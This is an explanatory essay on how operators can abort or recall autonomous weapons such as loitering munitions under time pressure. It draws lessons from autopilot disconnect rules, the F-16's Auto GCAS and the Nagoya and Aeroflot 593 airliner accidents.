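# Human override and recall of autonomous weapon systems under time pressure

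## What recall means and how much time it needs

Human override means that a person stops or redirects an autonomous weapon that is already carrying out a task. This is needed when the target turns out to be wrong, civilians appear, or a commander changes the order after launch. Pilots and drivers have long been able to overrule an autopilot or an automatic brake, but the user of an armed drone may have only seconds to override it, and people can die if the command comes late.

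Suppose a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and then flies into a target, has begun its dive on a pickup truck. The operator approved the attack half a minute ago. The drone's software now keeps the truck centred in the camera picture and steers towards it, a stage called terminal guidance. Then the operator sees that the men getting out of the truck are carrying spades and may be civilians.

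Operators of some munitions can cancel an attack after launch. ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), which carries the maker's own announcement, says that operators of the Switchblade, a small munition that soldiers launch from a tube, can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and then attack again on command. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, an online reference work, also puts the limit at a few seconds before impact. The operator has to notice a reason to cancel, understand it and press the button before that limit. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Flick of a Switch* describes a soldier who sees through the Switchblade's camera that a sniper has vanished and will "simply abort the mission". Pressing the button may well be simple, but noticing and understanding the reason to press it takes most of the time.

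### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person approves that particular attack. On the loop describes a human who supervises a weapon that selects and engages targets itself, and who can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. (States draw the legal lines around "autonomous weapon" in their own ways.)

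*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions and reports that makers advertise most of them as in-the-loop weapons, meaning that the operator authorises the strike, watches over a two-way radio link and can abort. The usual contrast is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar emissions and can attack without human intervention after activation, although it is unclear whether any force has used it that way. Bode and Watts distrust the in-the-loop label because they think sensor-based targeting may leave human control over particular attacks "more nominal than meaningful".

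A distracted operator or a jammed radio prevents an attack if the weapon needs human approval (in the loop), but lets it go ahead if the weapon needs a human veto to stop it (on the loop). A weapon can change from the first kind to the second during a single flight. The operator in the example is in the loop while the munition circles. Once it dives under its own guidance, it will hit unless the operator stops it, so for those last seconds the operator is effectively on the loop. A stop command can therefore come too late even for weapons that their makers truthfully sell as human-in-the-loop.

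Unlike the operator with the truck, a supervisor of a fully autonomous weapon has the further handicap of not knowing in advance where to look. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that the surroundings trigger such a weapon, so its user does not know the specific target, time or place of the attack when activating it.

### Four things that people call override

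In its broadest sense, an override is a human action that supersedes a machine's current command, whether or not the human then takes control. Many writers use the word more narrowly. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives taking manual control as the example of an override and lists deactivation alongside it. In practice, the word covers four acts that differ considerably in what the person must do and in the state in which the weapon is left.

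The smallest intervention is a veto, in which the human forbids one action and changes nothing else. Vetoing an attack that has already begun is called an abort, or a wave-off by munition makers. Taking over is a larger intervention because the human stops the machine's steering and then has to steer. Control passes from machine to human in a handover, which either the human or the machine can start. Redirecting means cancelling one target and supplying another. The Switchblade's "recommit" function lets the operator attack again after a cancelled attack, on the same target or a new one. AeroVironment lists recommit and wave-off as common to its current Switchblade models.

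Recall goes furthest because it ends all autonomous operation and makes the weapon harmless, by returning, holding, disarming or destroying it. An abort may leave the munition in the air with a live warhead, and if its software is still permitted to search for targets, it may find the truck again.

### Why a veto asks less than a takeover

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. It deals mostly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when the automatic system fails. Taking over requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, while an inexperienced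 one makes it swing around the target value. After long enough spent monitoring, the experienced operator controls the process no better than an inexperienced one. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a takeover is needed, so the operator then needs more skill than in normal running.

To veto an attack, the operator only has to judge that it should not go on and make one hand movement. They don't have to fly the munition or find out why its software targeted a truck full of farm workers.

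That judgement can still be hard. Bainbridge observed that if a computer decides faster than a person, on more data, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the software's sensors pick up a launcher under the tarpaulin and the operator sees only spades, the operator may not be able to tell which is right. A rule that doubt is enough to stop makes the decision easier, since the operator then has to establish only that the doubt exists. But if the abort is a mistake, troops under fire from that truck remain in danger, and the ability to attack again helps them only if the truck is still there a minute later.

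### Where a stopped weapon ends up

Every stop command leaves the machine in some state. A safe state is one that a system can enter and remain in without causing harm, and for a car this usually means standing still. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Her example of a process that does not allow this was an aircraft in the air, which someone or something has to stabilise instead.

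Like an aircraft, a diving munition cannot be stopped safely just by cutting its motor, because the armed warhead would keep falling towards roughly the same spot. A useful stop command has to make the munition pull up and hold, make the warhead safe, or destroy the munition where it can do no damage. The munition can hold only until its battery runs out. The Switchblade cannot land for reuse, so according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* the operator can destroy it in flight if no target has appeared when the battery runs low. Bode and Watts note that operators can recover some other loitering munitions that have not detonated.

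The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, asks for the same thing of artificial intelligence in general. Its *AI Guardrails for Human Use* lists a "safe fallback state" among its few requirements, along with testing the human and the system together. A weapon's designer has to choose that state beforehand, because an operator with four seconds left has no time to work out where the debris might fall.

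### The time budget

The point of no return is the last moment at which a stop can still prevent the harm. A stop command works only if

notice + judge + command + transmit + respond < time left until the point of no return

where the clock starts when the sign of trouble first comes into view. The two sides together make up the time budget.

| Term | What the time goes on | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
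| Notice | The sign is there to see and the operator has not yet seen it | The human, and the link, since the video arrives late |
| Judge | The operator works out what the sign means and decides to stop the attack | The human |
| Command | The operator finds and works the control, after asking a superior if the rules require it | The human |
| Transmit | The command travels to the weapon | The link |
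| Respond | The weapon processes the command and begins to turn away or to make its warhead safe | The vehicle |

The right-hand side depends on the vehicle too. A munition needs time and height to turn clear of the truck, so its point of no return comes before impact, and it comes earlier for a fast, heavy munition than for a slow one that turns tightly. (That turn must count only once. Here it sets the point of no return, and "respond" covers just the delay before the turn starts.)

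A 2017 incident near Mosul provides actual times for calling off a strike, though the aircraft was crewed. *Navy Pilot's Gutsy Last-Second Call Saves Civilian Lives Near Mosul* (2017) reports that a US Navy crew had clearance to bomb and about 20 seconds until release. The bomb would have hit within about 45 seconds of the drop. One of the aircrew thought he saw someone leave a building, could not tell whether it was a soldier or a civilian, and called an abort over the radio. Over the next ten minutes, hundreds of civilians came out of the buildings next door. Impact was up to about 65 seconds away at the start, but the crew had only the 20 seconds before release to stop the strike, unless they could steer the bomb away after dropping it. I think that was enough time partly because doubt alone was sufficient reason to abort.

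The Kabul drone strike of August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a child was visible on surveillance video minutes before the strike, and that the Air Force's inspector general thought the analysts watching from Qatar could easily have missed it. People flew that drone remotely, so the case isn't evidence about autonomy, but it does show that the time people need to notice a problem has no upper limit. Minutes were available, but nobody noticed the child, so nobody began to judge whether to stop the strike or to send a command, and a faster radio link would not have helped.

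Bainbridge gave advice for processes in which a human response takes too long. Operators can shut a plant down by hand if it can keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If failures develop somewhat faster, operators can gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

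### Situation awareness, and why watchers have less of it

How long the human terms take depends largely on what the operator already knows when the trouble starts. The standard description of this knowledge comes from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, who defined situation awareness as perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. She treats these as three levels, each of which depends on the one before it. Puscas gives the example of a tactical commander who knows where the enemy's forces are, understands how the arrival of certain aircraft affects the plan, and can predict where those aircraft will attack. The operator of the diving munition reaches the first level by seeing long objects in the men's hands, the second by recognising that the objects are spades and the men are probably farm workers, and the third by realising that the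 munition will reach the men before they have walked clear.

An operator can reach the first level and still go wrong at the second. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter and shot it down. Puscas blames too much trust in the ship's combat system and a poorly designed display, which gave the controllers the impression that the aircraft was descending towards them.

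Someone who has only been watching starts with less awareness at every level, partly because attention fades. Drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a motivated person can keep effective attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. A single flight of a small loitering munition may end sooner, so this limit matters more for a supervisor who watches one weapon after another through a shift.

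Her other reason applies even to an alert watcher. People who run a process by hand keep predictions and half-made decisions about what to do next in their heads, rather than raw readings. They need time to form these predictions and decisions. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information to go on.

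Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then let the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control the operator had kept made a large difference. They thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. The number of seconds lost in a navigation exercise does not carry over to a strike, but the delay was in deciding, which is the "judge" term of the budget.

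In this research, "out of the loop" describes a person who has lost track of what the machine is doing, which differs from its meaning for weapons. Such a person may still have a working abort button within reach. According to slides from a National Academies event, people in this state stop looking at what the automation is working on, or do not understand what it is doing when it fails, and then intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

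The obvious remedy is to keep the operator busy with part of the task. For this reason, Endsley and David Kaber examined divisions of labour between full manual control and full automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Drone operators seem to prefer such a division. Puscas cites studies in which operators on reconnaissance missions wanted to "fly the camera" and leave the aircraft's roll and pitch to the machine. An operator who has been steering the camera around the truck will probably recognise the spades sooner than one who looks at the picture only when an alarm sounds.

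The difficulty persists as automation improves, and may grow. The more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisor is to have the critical information when it fails. Puscas, following Endsley, calls this the automation conundrum. Bainbridge had already suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, might need the greatest investment in operator training. Forty years later, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley found Bainbridge's warnings still valid and added that people have trouble understanding an AI system and recognizing its limits.

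Aircraft and cars are the natural comparison for weapons because pilots and drivers have been overriding automatic systems for decades. Investigators have also examined many cases in which the override failed or came too late, often with second-by-second recordings of what the machine and the human did.

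## How pilots disconnect and overrule an autopilot

An autopilot steers an aircraft by moving the same control surfaces a pilot would move by hand. In older designs, its motors pull on the cables behind the control column. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer moves the surfaces in response to either the pilot's controls or the autopilot. Pilots can take back control at any moment, and on most flights they do so shortly before landing.

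The US rule on how pilots disconnect and overrule an autopilot in airliners and other large aircraft is 14 CFR 25.1329. eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, the government's online text, gives the rule as it stood in June 2026. *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the agency rewrote the rule to deal with weaknesses in flight guidance systems. The FAA's advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way to meet the rule, though manufacturers may propose another. The circular gives far more detail than the rule about what pilots should feel, hear and be able to reach.

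The circular uses "override" only when a pilot acts against an autopilot that is still engaged, for example by pulling on the control column. Switching the autopilot off is also an override in the broader sense.

### The disconnect button

Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot by pressing a button once on their control wheel or, in an Airbus, on their sidestick. If the aircraft is in trim, meaning that its tail is set to hold a steady path without anyone pushing or pulling the controls, it flies much as before until the pilot moves them. Disconnecting the autopilot also turns on a red light and sounds an alarm. The alarm is a wail on a Boeing 737, while Airbus crews call theirs the "cavalry charge" because it resembles the bugle call. A second press of the button silences it.

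The FAA wants pilots to be able to find the autopilot disconnect button without looking and press it without shifting their grip, while the other hand stays on the thrust levers. Pressing it should not nudge the controls, and pilots should be unlikely to press it by accident. The circular also warns about habits carried over from other aircraft. Pilots who changed aircraft types have confused the button that disconnects the automatic throttle with the one that commands a go-around (the climb away from an abandoned landing), because the two aircraft have these buttons in different places. An operator who moves between two models of munition could make the same mistake with an abort button.

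The alarm sounds even when a pilot disconnects the autopilot on purpose because, according to the FAA, someone has to start flying by hand immediately. The rule therefore requires a warning that both pilots can see and hear and cannot confuse with any other in the cockpit. According to the circular, the warning should last long enough for the crew to recognise it and continue until someone silences it or re-engages the autopilot. The automatic throttle has its own disconnect buttons on the thrust levers, and disconnecting it requires only a caution, the next level of alert down.

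The rule also limits the jolt, or "transient", when the autopilot disengages. In normal conditions the jolt may be no more than minor, meaning that it may slightly raise the crew's workload or cause some discomfort in the cabin but must not significantly reduce safety margins. In rare or abnormal conditions, such as a system failure, the jolt may even cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it must still not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

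### Disconnecting by force

A pilot who gets a collision warning may pull hard on the controls before thinking to press the disconnect button. Many autopilots therefore disconnect when they sense a strong enough push or pull on the controls. The aircraft then responds to the pilot's inputs, and the same alarm sounds as when the pilot presses the button.

The designer has to choose how much force on the control column will disconnect the autopilot. The FAA says that an accidental bump while a pilot is climbing into the seat should not be enough. It gives 25 pounds of force (about 110 newtons) as a threshold that has worked on some aircraft when they are not on approach. Some manufacturers set a higher threshold for approach and landing, because an unwanted disconnection is more dangerous close to the ground.

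A pilot who pulls with less force than the threshold can end up worse off than one who does nothing. If the pilot pulls gently to raise the nose while the autopilot is holding it down, an autopilot that can also adjust the trim may move the tail further and further towards nose-down to cancel the pull. When it finally disconnects, the aircraft is badly out of trim and pitches sharply. This has destroyed airliners. The rule now prohibits the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force, and the circular lists trim that opposes the pilot as an example.

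Some autopilots do not disconnect when the pilot pushes against the controls. The pilot overpowers the autopilot for as long as the push lasts, no disconnection alarm sounds, and the autopilot then resumes steering. The FAA accepts this if neither the push nor a sudden release creates a hazard. Its flight tests therefore include a long, deliberate override, after which the pilot presses the disconnect button and the testers observe how the aircraft reacts.

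### When the autopilot disconnects itself

An autopilot needs measurements of the aircraft's speed, height and attitude. Airliners usually get these from several independent sets of sensors, and the computers compare the results. If one of three airspeed readings differs from the other two, the computers can discard it. If no two agree, the autopilot has no reliable airspeed and disconnects without any action by the pilots. An alarm sounds, the aircraft stays at first on roughly its last path, and the crew has to fly it by hand with the same doubtful readings that caused the autopilot to disconnect.

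An autopilot can also disconnect automatically after it has masked a problem for a long time. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot keeps the wings level by gradually increasing its correction, so the aircraft looks steady to the pilots. When the autopilot can't correct any further, it disconnects and the aircraft rolls, which may surprise them. The FAA says such cases have ended in loss of control.

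The circular's remedy, called "bark before bite", is to sound an alert while the autopilot can still control the aircraft, early enough for the crew to disconnect it themselves with their hands ready on the controls. The FAA prefers the autopilot to stay engaged when the aircraft is out of trim, but if it has to disconnect, the alert should come well before. *SE032*, a safety recommendation on autopilot design, adds that an autopilot's internal monitoring should not disconnect it while it is properly correcting a deviation.

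Pilots who know what the autopilot is doing will also be less surprised when it stops. The rule requires the cockpit to display the current mode and any mode armed to follow it, and a switch's position does not count as a display. But the FAA admits that these displays have proved unclear or too easy to overlook, especially when the crew is busy. It suggests adding an alert where missing a mode change would be dangerous.

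The FAA's method for testing autopilot failures counts the pilot's response time in much the same way as the time budget for a strike. Testers introduce a fault, such as a hardover, in which the autopilot drives a control surface to its stop. They then measure how long the pilot needs to recognise the fault, the reaction time from recognition to the start of the recovery, and the recovery itself. Recognition should normally count for at least one second. It ends when a pilot with no view outside could be expected to see the need to act from the motion of the aircraft, a steep bank or an alert. Movement of the control column alone does not count as recognition, presumably because pilots cannot be relied on to be watching it.

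### Removing the power

The rule requires the manufacturer to assess what would happen if the autopilot did not disengage on command. If the assessment shows that a backup is needed, the FAA accepts the engagement switch in its "off" position, a bar on the autopilot's control panel, or the trim switch on the control wheel. The backup should work independently of the main disconnect button. The manufacturer also has to consider whether the backup could fail unnoticed, which is a real danger because crews rarely use it.

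The circular does not accept circuit breakers as a means of disengagement. Pulling the right breaker would cut the autopilot's power, with much the same effect on the aircraft as an ordinary disconnection. But the pilot would have to let go of the controls and find one breaker among dozens, often on a panel overhead or behind the seat. If the same breaker feeds the alarm, the alarm may not sound.

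Cutting power is an accepted way to stop a trim motor that runs when it should not. On the Boeing 737, two switches between the pilots cut off the electric trim, and the crew then trims with a hand wheel. The switches stop the motor but leave the trim where the motor put it. The wheel may be very hard to turn at high speed, so a pilot who cuts the power late may be left with an aircraft that is still badly out of trim.

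### Limits that remain when the autopilot is off

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Automatic functions that keep the aircraft inside it are called envelope protection. The rule requires the autopilot to provide some of this protection, in that it must not steer the aircraft to an unsafe speed. On fly-by-wire airliners, the flight-control computers have their own protections, which still apply after the pilot presses the disconnect button to turn off the autopilot and fly by hand.

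Airbus builds in limits that no amount of force on the sidestick can override while the aircraft is in "normal law", the set of control rules that applies when everything is working. If the pilot of an A320 holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to 67 degrees and no further. If the pilot holds it fully back, the computers stop short of the angle at which the wings would stall, and they limit the load on the aircraft to 2.5 times its weight with the flaps up.

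Boeing builds soft limits into its flight controls. If the pilot of a 777 banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold the bank by pushing harder. The control column likewise becomes harder to pull back as the aircraft slows towards a stall. The pilot can feel from the extra force that the aircraft is nearing a limit, and must make a deliberate effort to go past it.

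The main argument for hard limits is that they save time. A pilot who sees a mountainside ahead can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will deliver nearly the steepest climb the aircraft can manage without stalling. Without the limits, the pilot would have only a few seconds to judge how close the aircraft was to stalling, and might pull too cautiously or cause a stall out of fright. A limit that pilots can override by using more force also gives less protection against panic, because frightened people push hard.

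Boeing argues that engineers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a pilot may sensibly damage an aircraft to save it. The usual example is a China Airlines 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the aircraft's design load, and landed it with parts of the tail missing. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have lengthened the recovery, though it might also have prevented some of the damage.

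Hard limits also depend on the sensors. In 2008, bad data about the angle of the airflow led the computers of an Airbus A330 to pitch it down in cruise. When the computers detect that their data are unreliable, they drop to simpler control rules with fewer protections, and the crew has to remember which limits still exist. Pilots can also force that change by switching off some of the units that supply the data, and Airbus has told crews to do so if blocked sensors make the aircraft push its nose down. An Airbus pilot can therefore get past the limits, but must first diagnose the fault and know the procedure. A Boeing pilot needs only to push harder, which seems better when the computer is wrong and seconds count, though the Airbus design is better when the pilot is wrong.

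### When the aircraft overrules the pilot

The F-16 fighter has a system that takes control from its pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have fainted under high g-forces, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had six different manual warning systems before engineers automated the response.

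The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It compares the aircraft's position and motion with a digital terrain map and continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. USPTO's *Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)*, the patent for a related NASA design, lists the same steps: sense the aircraft's state, look up the terrain, simulate an escape and check it against the heights along the way. Auto GCAS acts only when the simulated escape is about to stop clearing the ground. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

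A worked example shows how late that is. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees with its wings level, at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots). It loses 125 metres of height every second. The height it needs for the pull-up, at constant speed, is

height lost = (v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity, γ is the dive angle and n is the load in the pull-up, here 5. This comes to about 210 metres. An aircraft at that height that stayed on its path would hit the ground in 1.7 seconds. (A real system has to start somewhat higher, because the load takes time to build up, the aircraft may need to roll first, and neither the map nor the navigation is perfect.)

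Suppose the system only warned the pilot, who needed three seconds to notice the warning, understand it and pull up. The aircraft would fall another 375 metres in that time, so the warning would have to sound at 585 metres. Fighter pilots routinely dive lower than that on purpose and pull out in good time. They would often hear the warning when nothing was wrong, and would learn to ignore it or switch it off.

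The designers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter organisation, states that the system must activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Because the system waits until the last moment, a competent pilot has every chance to recover first, and any recovery it makes is almost certainly needed. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours, along with very low passes to check for unneeded recoveries, known as "nuisance fly-ups". Engineers have since flown a Learjet with a research version that predicts five escape paths up to 12.5 times a second. It acts only when all five end in the terrain, so it can wait longer than a version with fewer paths.

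Fighter pilots accepted the idea of the system taking control more readily than one might expect. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, the NASA engineer Mark Skoog recalls them saying that a pilot with only split seconds left to react has obviously not understood the situation. "Take me out of the loop," they told him. He found senior officers harder to persuade. According to the article, the system usually needs control for a second or less, although the dive in its example would take about three seconds to level out.

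EAA's *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (2018) describes a system that warns the pilot, locks the pilot's controls, flies the recovery and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The lock cannot be complete, because Lockheed Martin describes a student who fainted in a hard turn, regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and added to the pull himself. The company also confirms that the pilot can override the system but does not describe how. The control is probably the paddle switch on the stick, which F-16 pilots already use to interrupt the autopilot. A pilot would have good reason to cancel the recovery if the map or the navigation were wrong. If both were right, a pilot who cancelled would have almost no time to reverse the decision, because the system acts only just before escape becomes impossible.

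NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report from December 2026, gives the latest count. It quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business as saying that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, had earlier counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's web page, parts of which date from about 2019, also gives 13 and 12, so the December figure may be an old one. The counts cover aircraft that were about to hit the ground, and in one case the system recovered the aircraft just over 500 feet up.

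Israel is also due to fit Auto GCAS to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### What these designs take for granted

All of these systems assume a trained person on board. Even Auto GCAS, which can manage without a conscious pilot for a few seconds, returns control to the pilot afterwards. A pilot can feel the aircraft lurch or see the horizon tilt, and the FAA counts such cues towards recognising a failure. The operator of a loitering munition cannot feel it move and sees delayed video from its camera. Pilots also disconnect an autopilot on nearly every flight, so the action is a habit, whereas an operator may never have aborted a real attack.

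They also rely on a control path inside the aircraft. The button's signal travels through a few metres of wire, so it arrives almost instantly and an enemy cannot jam it. Installing such a path can be difficult. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, older F-16s with analogue controls need new wiring, structural work and a special flight-control computer before they can have Auto GCAS. A radio link adds further problems. AFRL has a version that also prevents mid-air collisions, which requires aircraft to transmit their positions to each other. It flew successfully in tests in 2017, but the laboratory later reported that it could not field the system because it lacked a data link that was fast, encrypted and fit for operational use.

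The disconnect button depends on the aircraft continuing to fly for some seconds with nobody steering. An airliner in trim at cruising height does this well, and the limits on the jolt at disengagement exist partly to preserve those seconds. A munition in its final dive may be just as steady, but switching off its guidance would not save the people at the truck, so the disconnect button is a poor model for an abort button. Auto GCAS is a better model in this respect, because a single trigger starts a complete escape manoeuvre that engineers designed beforehand.

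## Aircraft accidents during handover and override

Five airliner crashes between 1994 and 2019 killed 913 people after control passed badly between the crew and the automation. All five aircraft could still fly when the trouble began. Investigators used flight recorders to reconstruct the automation's commands and the crew's responses almost second by second.

Two of the five accidents, both involving the Boeing 737 MAX, had the same cause, so the five show four kinds of failure. In contested control, the pilot and the autopilot steer against each other. In silent partial release, part of the autopilot disconnects without warning. In abrupt handover, the autopilot disconnects suddenly and leaves the crew with a situation they do not understand. In the fourth kind, an automatic function starts again after the pilot has overridden it.

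### Nagoya, 1994: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was about 1,070 feet up on approach to Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), he accidentally triggered a small lever that commands a go-around. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction a pilot pulls to reduce thrust. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path.

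The captain still wanted to land. He told the first officer to cancel the go-around mode and push the nose down. One of the pilots then switched on both autopilots, probably to select the landing mode and let them regain the path, but the investigators could not establish which pilot. The go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began to raise the nose while the first officer was pushing it down.

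The control column of an A300 moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces along the back of the horizontal tail. Trim tilts the whole horizontal tail. A pilot who pushed the column hard enough could overpower the autopilot at the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the trim and tilted the tail to raise the nose against the pilot's push. The whole tail has about three times the area of the elevators, so a degree of trim has much more effect than a degree of elevator. A push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode.

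| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 100 | The first officer triggers the go-around lever |
| 87 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots |
| about 69 | The trim comes close to its nose-up limit |
| 56 | The first officer disconnects both autopilots |
| 48 | An automatic stall protection adds thrust, which pitches the nose up further |
| 42 | The captain takes the controls and pushes the column fully forward |
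| 34 | The captain gives up the landing and adds power |
| 20 | The stall warning sounds |
| 14 | The aircraft tops out at about 1,730 feet and begins to fall |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

Almost a minute before the crash, the first officer disconnected both autopilots, so they no longer worked against him, but the trim stayed where they had set it. Two seconds later he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. Twelve seconds after that, the captain took control. He used the trim switch only in short presses, and the investigators inferred from this that he did not know how far out of trim the aircraft was. Earlier, the crew had tried the trim switch three times while the autopilots were on, when it has no effect.

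The crew got no direct alert that the trim was moving. The A300-600 had a warning sound for trim movement, which Airbus originally intended to work in automatic flight too. The British regulator asked Airbus to make it sound less often during automatic landings, but Airbus disabled it whenever an autopilot was in command. Two trim wheels turned beside the pilots and two indicators showed the trim's position, but the cockpit was dark and the crew were looking at the runway and other instruments.

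The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors, including the crew's poor understanding of the modes, the captain's late takeover, the missing warning and the lack of a modification that Airbus had recommended. Airbus had designed the change after three broadly similar serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. It let a hard push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode as well, at least above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change to airlines in June 1993 but did not make it mandatory. China Airlines decided to modify each flight-control computer when it next went in for repair. The airline had sent eight computers for repair in 1992, but it sent none between the recommendation and the crash.

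China Airlines finished the modification by September 1994, and regulators in France, Japan and the United States made it compulsory. The Commission thought the modification would have disconnected the autopilots in response to the first officer's push and prevented the accident. It based this conclusion on the design and the recorded data, not on experience in service. Even with the modification, a pilot who pushed against a go-around near the ground could still drive the trim the wrong way. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked for disconnection at any altitude and in any mode.

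A munition could have the same fault if the abort command only competed with the guidance software. The operator might turn the munition away for a moment while the software steadily increased its correction back towards the truck. The abort has to cancel the guidance command at its source. It also has to undo any changes the guidance has already made, because at Nagoya the danger continued after the autopilot was disconnected.

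### Aeroflot 593, 1994: half an autopilot

Five weeks before the Nagoya crash, on the night of 22 March, Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus A310, was cruising at 10,100 metres over Siberia from Moscow to Hong Kong. The captain on duty had let his 13-year-old daughter and then his 15-year-old son sit in his seat, and for each of them he turned the aircraft left and right with the autopilot's heading knob. The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) compares the two demonstrations. During the first, hardly any force acted on the control wheel and the aircraft returned to its course. During the second, the boy asked whether he could turn the wheel, and his father said yes.

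As the autopilot tried to roll out of the turn, someone was holding the wheel a few degrees to the right. The force rose to between 11 and 13 kilograms, and a clutch released the motor that moves the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. The autopilot could no longer control the bank, but it still held altitude. No light came on, no alarm sounded, and the displays still showed the mode that the captain had selected.

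| Seconds from the start of the release | Bank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 15° | The clutch releases the ailerons |
| 11 | 20° | The boy asks why the aircraft is turning |
| 20 to 24 | up to 45° | The pilots decide that it is entering a holding pattern |
| 27 | over 50° | The aircraft starts to shake as it nears a stall |
| 29 | 63° | The co-pilot turns his wheel against the roll |
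| 46 | about 80 to 90° | The rest of the autopilot disconnects, with an alarm |
| 156 | | The aircraft hits the ground |

All 75 people on board died.

A pilot holding one wheel alone would have felt the clutch release. The investigators concluded that the boy and the co-pilot were both holding their wheels, so the force was split between them, and the co-pilot could assume the boy had caused any change he felt. The clutch also released at a lower force than the 15 to 17 kilograms given in the manual. The roll then began at no more than a degree per second, too slowly for anyone to feel. When the boy noticed the turn, three experienced pilots (one of them travelling as a passenger) looked for a navigational cause and did not check the bank.

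An aircraft in a steep turn needs extra lift to hold its height, so the half of the autopilot that still worked kept raising the nose, which brought the wings close to a stall. The autopilot would have levelled the wings if it had been fully engaged, and would not have raised the nose if it had been fully disconnected. The co-pilot did not make the correct response, which was to disconnect the rest of the autopilot and push the column forward.

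The co-pilot acted six seconds after the bank passed the 45-degree operating limit and two seconds after the shaking began. The investigators considered this average for a pilot who has to detect a problem, identify it and choose a response. They thought six seconds would have been enough if they had started at a bank of 40 degrees or less. The aircraft passed 40 degrees only two or three seconds before it passed 45, so a conspicuous bank warning might have saved it. The investigators also cited research showing that a pilot who glances away from the instruments needs at least three seconds to readjust, and that one distracted for 24 seconds, as the captain had been, needs 10 or 11.

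When the shaking started, the captain shouted to hold the column, meaning that someone should stop the roll. His son may have taken him literally, because the left wheel stayed near its central position for the next three or four seconds while the co-pilot turned the right one. The investigators did not think this decided the outcome.

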